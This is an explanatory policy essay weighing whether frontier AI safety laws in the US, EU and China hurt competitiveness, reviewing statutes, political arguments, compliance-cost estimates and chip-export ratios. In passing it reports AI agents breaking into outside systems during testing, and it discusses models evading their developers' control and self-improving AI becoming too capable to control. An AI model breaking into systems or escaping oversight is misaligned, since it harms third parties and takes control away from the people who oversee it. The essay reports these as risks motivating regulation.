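# Does AI safety regulation harm innovation and competitiveness? The objection, the evidence, and the reply that capability already leaks

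## What AI safety rules require, and of whom

AI safety regulation places legal duties on developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models to prevent severe harm, such as mass-casualty weapons or large cyberattacks. The duties include testing models, publishing safety plans, reporting incidents, maintaining security and undergoing audits. The European Union adopted such rules in 2024 and California in 2025; New York and Illinois followed. Critics argue that the rules slow domestic developers and let a rival, usually China, take the lead. One reply is that rivals already gain the leaders' capabilities through theft, copying and open release, so moving faster gives less of an advantage than it seems to. Both arguments make assumptions about what the laws require.

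### Basic terms

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone who has the file can run and modify the model. Many leading companies keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and cannot recall the copies afterwards.

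Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model. Lawmakers measure it in operations, or single steps of arithmetic, because a developer can estimate that number before anyone knows what the finished model can do. A frontier developer is, loosely, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. American state laws make this definition precise by setting a compute threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the California statute, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including any later training the developer adds to the original run.

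The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train it, a figure cited in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). At the chip's peak speed of roughly 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, that is at most 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of California's threshold. Compute is a rough proxy for capability, so a strong model can fall below the threshold.

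Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives it much of that model's ability at lower cost. According to a client alert on JD Supra, the first version of New York's law covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amended law has no such clause, and neither do the laws in California and Illinois. These laws cover a distilled model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

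### Rules on developers and rules on users

Most AI laws have little to do with frontier developers. They govern uses of AI such as scoring loan applicants, screening CVs or sorting hospital patients, and the duties fall mainly on the organisation that uses the system and the vendor that supplied it. These laws aim to prevent unfair or unexplained decisions about individuals, and the model involved may be small and cheap. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, likewise distinguishes state bills on frontier models from those on companion chatbots, mental health treatment or automated decisions.

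Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is a well-known American law on the use of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed a lighter, notice-based replacement on May 14, 2026. The EU AI Act contains both kinds of rule, so claims about "the AI Act" are hard to use as evidence when they don't specify which kind. Prabhakar and colleagues note that its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, whereas a later regulation revised the schedule for several of its duties on high-risk uses.

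Critics who say frontier rules harm competitiveness often cite evidence about rules on use. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that federal pre-emption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI, and that the whole estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Adoption by banks, shops and hospitals falls mostly under rules on use. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but only two governors signed a law on frontier developers that year.

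The group's president, Matt Schruers, made a similar argument at a panel in December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he used online age verification to illustrate the burden of conflicting state laws, and that he worried most about smaller businesses. He may well be right about both, but a small business that does not train a model above 10^26 operations has no obligations under the frontier laws.

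### What developers owe

The table sets out the main instruments. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws in more detail.

| Law or order | Who it covers | What they owe | In effect | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; the heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, transparency report at release, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
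| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Framework and transparency report as in California; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in New York, with yearly disclosure, whistleblower protection and a yearly independent audit | January 1, 2027 (disclosure); January 1, 2028 (framework, audit) | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
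| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers; extra duties for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Documentation, information for downstream firms, copyright compliance; with systemic risk, also evaluation, mitigation, incident reports and security | August 2025 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers who volunteer | Government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Signed June 2, 2026 | None |
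| China's generative AI rules | Providers of models to the public, of any size | Registration, vetting of training data, testing before release | August 2023 | None of their own; other statutes supply the penalties |

California's statute requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they handle ten topics, including dangerous-capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, security for unreleased weights and risks from developers' internal use of their own models. The state can fine a company for breaking its framework, but the company decides what the framework contains, because the legislature did not write a safety standard. The legislature also conceded in its findings that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily.

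None of the three states requires an official's approval before a release. The transparency report is due before or at deployment, and a company can include it in the technical report it would publish anyway. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, and incident reports are exempt from public-records law. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

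All three states define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

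Theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer would not have to report a theft merely because a rival used the stolen weights to catch up. This is an odd gap, given how much of the debate concerns stolen capability. Developers must also describe their security practices, but that fills the gap only partly, because the laws set no minimum level of security.

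A company that trains a model above 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million must still produce a transparency report and incident reports, but the penalty clauses mention only large developers. For a company at the $500 million threshold, California's maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue per violation. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated in the state, so a Chinese company that offered a large enough model there would have the same duties as an American one.

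New York's law was originally stricter. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes an amendment that adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final version also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

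Illinois is the third state with a frontier AI law and the first to require an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may hold no financial interest in the developer, sees unredacted documents, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks compliance with the statute, including the company's own framework, but does not separately judge whether the model is safe. Like California, Illinois protects employees who report dangers, but both states cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents.

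The EU's rules apply to smaller models than the American rules do. Any provider of a general-purpose model must provide documentation, and under Article 51 a model is presumed to pose systemic risk at a tenth of the American compute threshold. Article 101 ties fines to the company's turnover. The European Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026, a year after the duties themselves took effect.

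Executive Order 14409 is weaker than much of the commentary on it implies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers who take part may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Public release can come later still. This part of the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

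China's rules on generative AI are the only ones in the table under which companies have had to wait for a regulator's consent. According to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, a company registers its model with the government and tests it before release with thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics. The model must give "correct" answers to at least 90% of them. Early on, some companies waited several months. Beijing has since added other rules, including mandatory labels on AI-generated content. The 2023 regulation was mainly meant to protect the state's control of information, so it fits the term "AI safety regulation" only loosely, but it burdens developers more than anything the American states have enacted.

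### Whether the state laws will last

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026, and the White House had spent a year trying to get rid of state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from certain federal broadband funds. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told Utah's Senate leadership in February 2026 that a frontier AI bill there was "unfixable", and the bill died. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill.

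The House has come closer to a bargain. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported a bipartisan draft in June. In July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what California, New York and Illinois require. It would leave in place state rules on organisations that use AI.

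On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would make the federal rules a floor, so stricter state laws would stand. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, which improves the odds of a floor rather than a ban, though the party's leaders have not yet decided which committees will handle AI.

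## The competitiveness objection, premise by premise

The argument that safety rules could cost the United States its lead over China has four premises, whether critics direct it at state laws or federal ones:

1. Safety rules slow or burden domestic developers.
2. The rules slow rivals less, or not at all.
3. The difference is large enough to cost the country its lead, or to drive capital and talent abroad.
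4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rules prevent.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If a burden fell equally on both countries, the gap between them would stay the same, and an unequal burden could still be too small to matter. Even losing the lead could be justified if it prevented a catastrophe.

### The argument at its strongest

The claim that rules burden developers is more convincing when the burden is delay than when it is paperwork. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay on AI policy, notes that developers train frontier models at enormous cost and recoup a significant fraction of it in the few months after release. A rule that delays a release can cut into those months if a competitor's next model still arrives on schedule. If the rule delays all competitors equally, the selling period starts later but does not get much shorter.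 The damage therefore depends on whether developers have competitors the rule doesn't cover.

American rules could fall mainly on American companies even when the text also covers Chinese developers, as New York's does. A state can fine a company with American offices and revenue far more easily than one without them. American companies also have far more computing power than Chinese ones, so they are more likely to cross the compute threshold, which DeepSeek's V3 fell well short of.

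Whether the difference would erase the lead depends on whether delays accumulate. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and a law holds every American release for one month while Chinese releases go ahead on time. If American developers keep training the next model during the wait, every release comes a month late, so the lead falls to five months and stays there. But if they can't start training a model until the previous one is released, they lose a month with every generation, and the lead is gone after six generations. The law in this example is stricter than current law, since none of the three state laws makes a developer wait for approval.

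*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) gives the most detailed critical account of the objection. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month gained by moving faster adds more to national security than near-term oversight could by reducing risk. On this view, governments should put off regulating until their lead is secure. Abiri rejects the three assumptions behind this belief: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules cause enough cost or delay to matter, and that reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

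Unlike the four premises, his list has no separate assumption about how much rivals regulate, although he discusses China's rules at length. It also treats the durability of the lead as a separate assumption, whereas in the four-premise version durability affects how bad losing the lead would be.

Abiri also argues against a rather weak version of the objection. An opponent of a particular rule only has to believe that it does more harm than it prevents, not that speed is worth more than *any* reduction in risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Someone with that view could accept most of what Abiri says and still oppose a licensing scheme.

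### Who relies on which premise

Vice President JD Vance argued against regulation at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*), and he promised to cut red tape (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*). He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", and said he would like to see a "deregulatory flavor" at the conference (The Hill, *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit*).

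That is an extreme form of the first premise, since it has regulation threatening the industry's existence and not just its speed. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* also quotes Vance as saying that the United States leads in AI and that the administration "plans to keep it that way". He warned that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, which supports the premise that losing the lead would be dangerous. But if rivals can steal AI, faster American development also gives them more to steal.

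Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, announced a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race" by saying that America should "outrace" China in innovation and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Abiri quotes this as a typical example of the objection. Cruz assumes that rules slow developers and that the slowdown is large enough to decide the race. His comparison with Europe does little to support the claim about rivals, because the rival he names is China, which has its own AI rules.

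President Trump applied the objection even to voluntary testing. In May 2026 he cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. Sheehan quotes his explanation that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The draft would have created a voluntary programme for testing models 90 days before release, and the order he signed about two weeks later cut the period to 30 days. His explanation supports the objection only if even a voluntary programme would slow companies enough to threaten the lead. Trump kept to his general position after signing, vowing at the end of September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

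David Sacks, until recently the White House's lead adviser on AI, has relied on different premises at different times. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, he said that President Biden's executive order on AI had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same" (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). There he plainly stated the premise that rivals are slowed less. In June 2026 he turned to the size of the effect, warning that overregulation could make America lose a lead of six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). A lead that short is easier to lose, but it is also worth less unless something decisive happens within those months.

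OpenAI made the fullest version of the argument in its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, said that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing" and that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. He listed state AI laws among China's strategic advantages, arguing that they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones and so let China gain from "regulatory arbitrage". He asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would shield participating companies from state rules on the security of frontier models.

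The letter covers all four premises, but its evidence on safety rules is weak. It cites 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year, but that count includes AI bills of every kind. It also makes the same argument about copyright, claiming that China will train on protected works anyway, so restrictions would only hold back American companies. This reasoning applies to almost any domestic rule that a rival ignores. It gives a reason to ask how much a rule burdens companies, but it doesn't show whether a particular safety duty burdens them much.

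In its submission, which Abiri also quotes, Google described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome", and asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Google is making a strong claim about how much policy matters. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the impact of policy "pales in comparison" with access to capital, researchers and computing power.

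These statements contain less about capital and talent going abroad. Anthropic's 2025 submission warned that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but because of an energy shortage, not safety rules. Abiri also cites a May 2023 Reuters report in which Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if its regulations proved too strict. He was describing a possible move while legislators were still negotiating the law.

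The argument is older than current AI models. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025 the firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to back candidates who favoured the industry's agenda. Transformer reports all three episodes and discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, which supports tighter rules. Both sides have money at stake, so their motives are a poor guide to whether the premises are true.

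### How the companies' positions changed

Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, compared four of the submissions to the Action Plan and found that the AI companies did not all want the same things. Anthropic, for example, asked the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment", and it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

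OpenAI has moved furthest since then. In June, its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework based on the state safety laws that the company's 2025 letter had treated as a benefit to China. It also proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint's most important requirements include evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, but these depend on steps the blueprint leaves out. Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI's Federal AI Blueprint*, a secondary summary, says that the Center could assess a model and recommend mitigations but could not block its release.

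In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) praised California, New York and Illinois for moving the country towards a common baseline. On September 9, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. OpenAI wanted testing standards, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting, and it asked Congress to act before adjourning in December. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates". If those gates could stop a release, OpenAI was asking for more than it had in June.

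OpenAI attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. The announcement also followed several incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and other developers broke into outside systems during testing. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that the company endorsed four California bills the same day, including two on independent evaluation and audits that the governor had just signed. OpenAI admitted that it had previously declined to endorse some of the bills. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company had lobbied against some of them.

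In 2025 OpenAI wanted one national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws, and it still wanted a national framework in 2026. But it had moved from favoring voluntary participation to favoring binding duties, and from asking for protection against state laws to supporting them until Congress acts. It still cared about foreign competition but had come to see a greater danger from the technology itself, which changes the comparison in the fourth premise. It also said that compatible international standards would be necessary, and these would reduce the difference in burden between American companies and their rivals.

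Some critics close to the White House told reporters that the large AI companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. But OpenAI's proposal would bind only the few developers at the frontier and leave open models unrestricted. The critics' complaint also does not fit easily with the competitiveness objection, because rules that mainly hurt small domestic companies may reduce competition inside the United States without slowing the companies at the front of the race with China.

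Anthropic has long accepted that America losing its lead in AI would be very bad, but it still supports safety regulation. In 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years, and that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

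The company wants to protect the lead by restricting chip exports instead. After DeepSeek's releases in early 2025, Amodei argued that these controls had become even more important for keeping democracies at the forefront. They slow the rival, so the leader does not have to give up safety rules to stay ahead. This weakens the step from "we must not lose the lead" to "we must not regulate", although the cost of each measure still matters.

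By mid-2026 Amodei was more worried that governments would act too late. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. In September he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which, according to the news agency ANI, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Coordination and cooperation would answer the second premise directly, because rivals would slow down too. But the rivals would have to agree, and Abiri notes that Washington has rejected strict international caps on frontier models because it says authoritarian competitors would ignore them.

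### China's own rules

Sheehan argues that China had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations for the four years up to June 2026, and that it largely caught up with the United States in the same period. Much of the rhetoric about the race suggests that Chinese developers face no rules, but Beijing has issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations. It began in 2021 with rules on recommendation algorithms, then restricted deepfakes, and in 2023 regulated generative AI.

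When China's generative AI rules took effect in mid-2023, its best models were far behind the American ones, and the gap looked likely to grow. Within two years Chinese companies had models that competed with American ones on capability and beat them on efficiency. So heavy regulation is compatible with fast progress.

Sheehan credits the progress to China's supply of researchers and the engineering resources of companies such as Alibaba, and does not claim that the rules caused it. He also thinks it helped that China issued narrow rules quickly, revised them often and left many details to technical standards that companies helped to write. Officials who had understood little about algorithms in 2022 learned from repeated meetings with developers, and enforcement became more reasonable.

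The rules still held some companies back. Some waited months for permission to release a model, and others looked at the requirements and gave up on generative AI for industrial applications. Nobody can observe how far China would have got without the rules, and it might have caught up sooner. Its experience also may not carry over to the United States, because China was a follower and could copy methods that a leader has to discover.

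Scholars disagree about how strictly China regulates AI. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor whose work Abiri cites, describes its approach as strategically lenient and thinks it may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones. The final version of the 2023 rules dropped two of the draft's most demanding provisions, a general licensing requirement and a clause on the truthfulness of outputs. It kept registration, security assessments and the requirement that content reflect "core socialist values". Sheehan and Zhang may disagree less than they seem to, because rules can be heavier than the few that American developers faced and still be much lighter than Beijing first proposed, and officials can enforce them selectively.

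The content of China's generative AI rules is another reason for caution. They apply to products offered to the public, so a company can keep training models while it waits for permission to release one. The required tests mainly cover a model's answers on politics and other sensitive subjects, and a developer can often fix a bad answer by filtering it or training the model to refuse. A test for dangerous cyber capabilities might show that a model is unsafe to release at all, or that thieves would have strong reasons to steal its weights. Both kinds of test take time before release, but the test of sensitive answers may be much easier to pass.

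The second premise is false if it means that Chinese developers work without regulation. But a defender of the objection can make the narrower claim that a new American law adds a burden in America and none in China, whatever rules China already has. That is true of any law a country passes alone, and Sheehan's evidence does not refute it. His evidence counts more against the third premise. Chinese developers carried a heavier burden than any proposed American law would impose, and they still closed most of the gap. One country's experience is not enough to establish how much regulation slows a leader, but it does make it harder to believe that a publication duty or a 30-day voluntary test would decide the race.

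### What it means to win

The fourth premise is that losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rules prevent. How bad the loss would be depends on what kind of technology AI is. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses electricity as an example. Thomas Edison got rich, but the United States did not come to rule the world, and all developed countries now have electricity. The essay makes the same point about cars and computers. If AI is like these technologies, a country that falls a few months behind has slightly worse AI for a while and then catches up.

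Nuclear weapons were different, because a country either had them or did not. According to the essay, AI would be like that only if a system crossed a threshold at which it could rapidly improve itself. A rival six months behind might then never catch up, because the leader's AI could produce years of further progress before the rival crossed the same threshold. Strategists call the result a "decisive strategic advantage". Transformer reports that this idea became influential in the Biden administration, alongside the belief that human-level AI was close.

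The essay, written before GPT-5, expressed doubt that AI would rapidly improve itself, because computing power often limits progress. Some later developments make the scenario more plausible. Amodei wrote in 2026 that AI models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. OpenAI based its September call for regulation on the prospect of AI speeding up its own development. It also said that fully autonomous self-improvement, the decisive case, "is not happening today", so it remains a forecast.

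Astral Codex Ten argues that some opponents of regulation contradict themselves when they dismiss the danger by calling AI a normal technology, then reject any delay because America must win the race. If AI is a normal technology, a short delay would do little harm. If the first self-improving system instead brings lasting power, safety would matter even more, because its developers would have almost no time to find and correct faults before it became too capable to control.

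The essay accepts part of one consistent reply. Someone who believes that rapid self-improvement is likely, and that some developers care more about safety than others, would want the careful developers to stay ahead so that they could slow down when the danger was greatest. On this view, rules that use up their lead early on minor risks could leave them too little time later. This may be the best case for the fourth premise, but it depends on the leader using that time for safety, and a developer with competitors close behind has a strong incentive not to. A legal duty to test is one way to make sure the leader does.

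It is also unclear whether China is in the same race. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI across the economy. The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. But China's latest five-year plan says the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the heads of several companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build it. Governments can change their plans, especially if they see a rival gaining an advantage, so China's current priorities offer only limited reassurance.

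Some Trump administration officials define winning more commercially. Sacks said that America wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning its chips, models and software. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent human-level AI a "distraction". Losing in this commercial sense could still do lasting damage, because customers who have built their work around one company's models may find it expensive to switch. But the loss would be one of sales and influence, and perhaps some military advantage. Officials who hold this view can't also argue that whoever gets there first will dominate permanently. For them, the fourth premise requires this loss to outweigh however much the state laws would reduce the risk of the mass-casualty attacks and billion-dollar disasters they target.

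## What frontier safety rules cost in money and time

Safety rules can slow a developer through compliance costs, which are the money and staff time spent on meeting a rule. They can also delay training, internal use or release, whatever the expense. Most published estimates cover only compliance costs, and they usually come to about 1% or less of the cost of building a model.

### An estimate of 1 to 2%

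Scott Alexander's essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, estimates the cost of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. Alexander starts with the cost of testing whether a model can hack critical infrastructure or help someone make a biological weapon. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests, and he guesses that their annual budgets are $5 million and $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries, so he rounds the total up to $25 million.

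He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. But people at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for third-party audits and location checks on chips, which he expected campaigners to ask for next. Illinois has since enacted an audit requirement.

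He then converted the 2% into compute. By his count, the United States had ten times as much as China. If every training run costs 2% more, the same budget buys about 2% less training, and the tenfold advantage falls to 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8 times.

Every input is a rough guess, and Alexander's training cost looks too high. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, put GPT-4's training cost at $78 million. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates in *Trends in AI* that the cost of frontier training rises 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, training would cost about $6 billion three and a half years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, a quarter of Alexander's lowest figure. Testing at $25 million would then be 0.4% of the training cost, or 4% with his tenfold allowance for staff and delay.

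Alexander's compute ratio was probably a little high too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about 7.2. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share at about an eighth of the world's total, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely through the cloud. With Epoch's ratio, a 4% cost reduces the American advantage from 7.2 to 6.9. That cost is twice Alexander's estimate, but its effect on the advantage is still small.

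### Other estimates

Wilson estimated that a developer could run a high-quality set of tests before release for about $235,000, which was 0.3% of what GPT-4 cost to train and 0.12% of what Google's Gemini cost. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024) gives a ceiling of 0.5%, but Wilson worked for that group, which favours mandatory testing, so the two figures are not independent. Alexander's $25 million is about a hundred times Wilson's figure, but it covers two organisations' work for a year, while hers covers one set of tests. Training costs have also risen about eightyfold since GPT-4 if Epoch's trend has held, so the two estimates differ much less as shares of training cost than they do in dollars.

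There seems to be no official or academic estimate of what SB 53, the amended RAISE Act or the EU's code of practice costs a frontier developer. The code is a voluntary guide to meeting the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the code's only statement about cost is that work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". Germany's statistical office has estimated compliance costs of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year for systems in high-risk uses, but a different part of the Act covers those systems.

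The closest European estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which calculated the cost of complying with a demanding draft by the European Parliament. The group, which wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, estimated that compliance would cost 0.07% of the investment in a model trained with 10^26 operations and 1.34% for one trained with 10^24. The share is smaller for larger models because compliance costs grow much more slowly than chip costs. For the larger model, compliance would cost about €1.4 million: €644,000 for five extra internal staff, €410,000 for outside evaluators and €360,000 for documents and quality management.

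Two choices make these percentages look small. First, the investment includes the full price of chips that a company can reuse for later models, which puts GPT-4 at €457 million, nearly six times the training cost that Wilson cites. Measured against her figure, GPT-4's compliance share would rise from 0.22% to more than 1%. Second, The Future Society counted salaries but not the cost of delay. The five staff in its estimate would spend more than five months evaluating the larger model, and if the release had to wait for them, the developer would lose more from the delay than it spent on their pay.

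American estimates of the paperwork are also low, including one from an opponent of New York's RAISE bill. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several language models to estimate the work required by the June 2025 version, which still included third-party audits. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Even at $1,000 an hour, the highest figure comes to $2.8 million, about 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold. So few hours probably could not cover serious testing as well as documents, and a language model's guess is weak evidence in any case.

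The one official estimate for a similar duty comes from the Commerce Department under President Biden, which proposed that frontier developers report to it every quarter. It put the work at 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Rinehart (2025) reports in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that three trade groups called this far too low, and that the head of a cryptocurrency company thought the rule could cost $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Official estimates of paperwork are often wrong. A federal review in 2018 found one that was too low by up to $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. But even the cryptocurrency executive's estimate is about 0.01% of the cost of a $6 billion training run.

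### The comparison with chip exports

Alexander argued that anyone worried about the lead should worry far more about selling chips to China. He took his figures from the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which projected how much computing power each country would add in 2026, measured in units of Nvidia's B300, then its flagship AI chip. American chip companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, and three quarters of those not going to China would stay in the United States. China would make the equivalent of 167,000. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would therefore add 31 times as much computing power as China.

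China's own output is so small that even modest smuggling would change the ratio a lot. If smugglers diverted 4% of American production, about 276,000 units, China's total would more than double and the ratio would fall to between 11 and 12. Alexander rounded this to 10. The institute also considered legal sales of the B30A, a planned chip with half the B300's performance at about half the price. If China bought 45% of the chips Nvidia had planned to make, the ratio would fall to between 1.7 and 2.4. In the most extreme case, where other American chip companies also sold to China, China would add slightly more than the United States.

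A safety rule would have to multiply American training costs by about 2.7 to reduce the ratio as much as smuggling does, and by a further factor of five to seven to match the legal sales as well. No estimate of the cost of safety rules is close to that. The comparison isn't exact, because the institute's ratios count one year's new chips and Alexander's tenfold advantage is a total, but the gap between those estimates and the required increases is too large for this to matter.

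Alexander also used the comparison to accuse some critics of inconsistency. David Sacks, then at the White House, opposed safety regulation because of the race with China while working to loosen controls on chip exports. The complaint about Sacks is fair, but safety rules still take money and time, even if they affect the race less than export controls do, and other critics could support both strict export controls and light regulation.

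President Trump did not approve the sale of Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B300 and B30A. He did allow sales of the H200, which is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Under the January 2026 rule, as described in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), officials would review each application, shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, and the chips would carry a 25% tariff.

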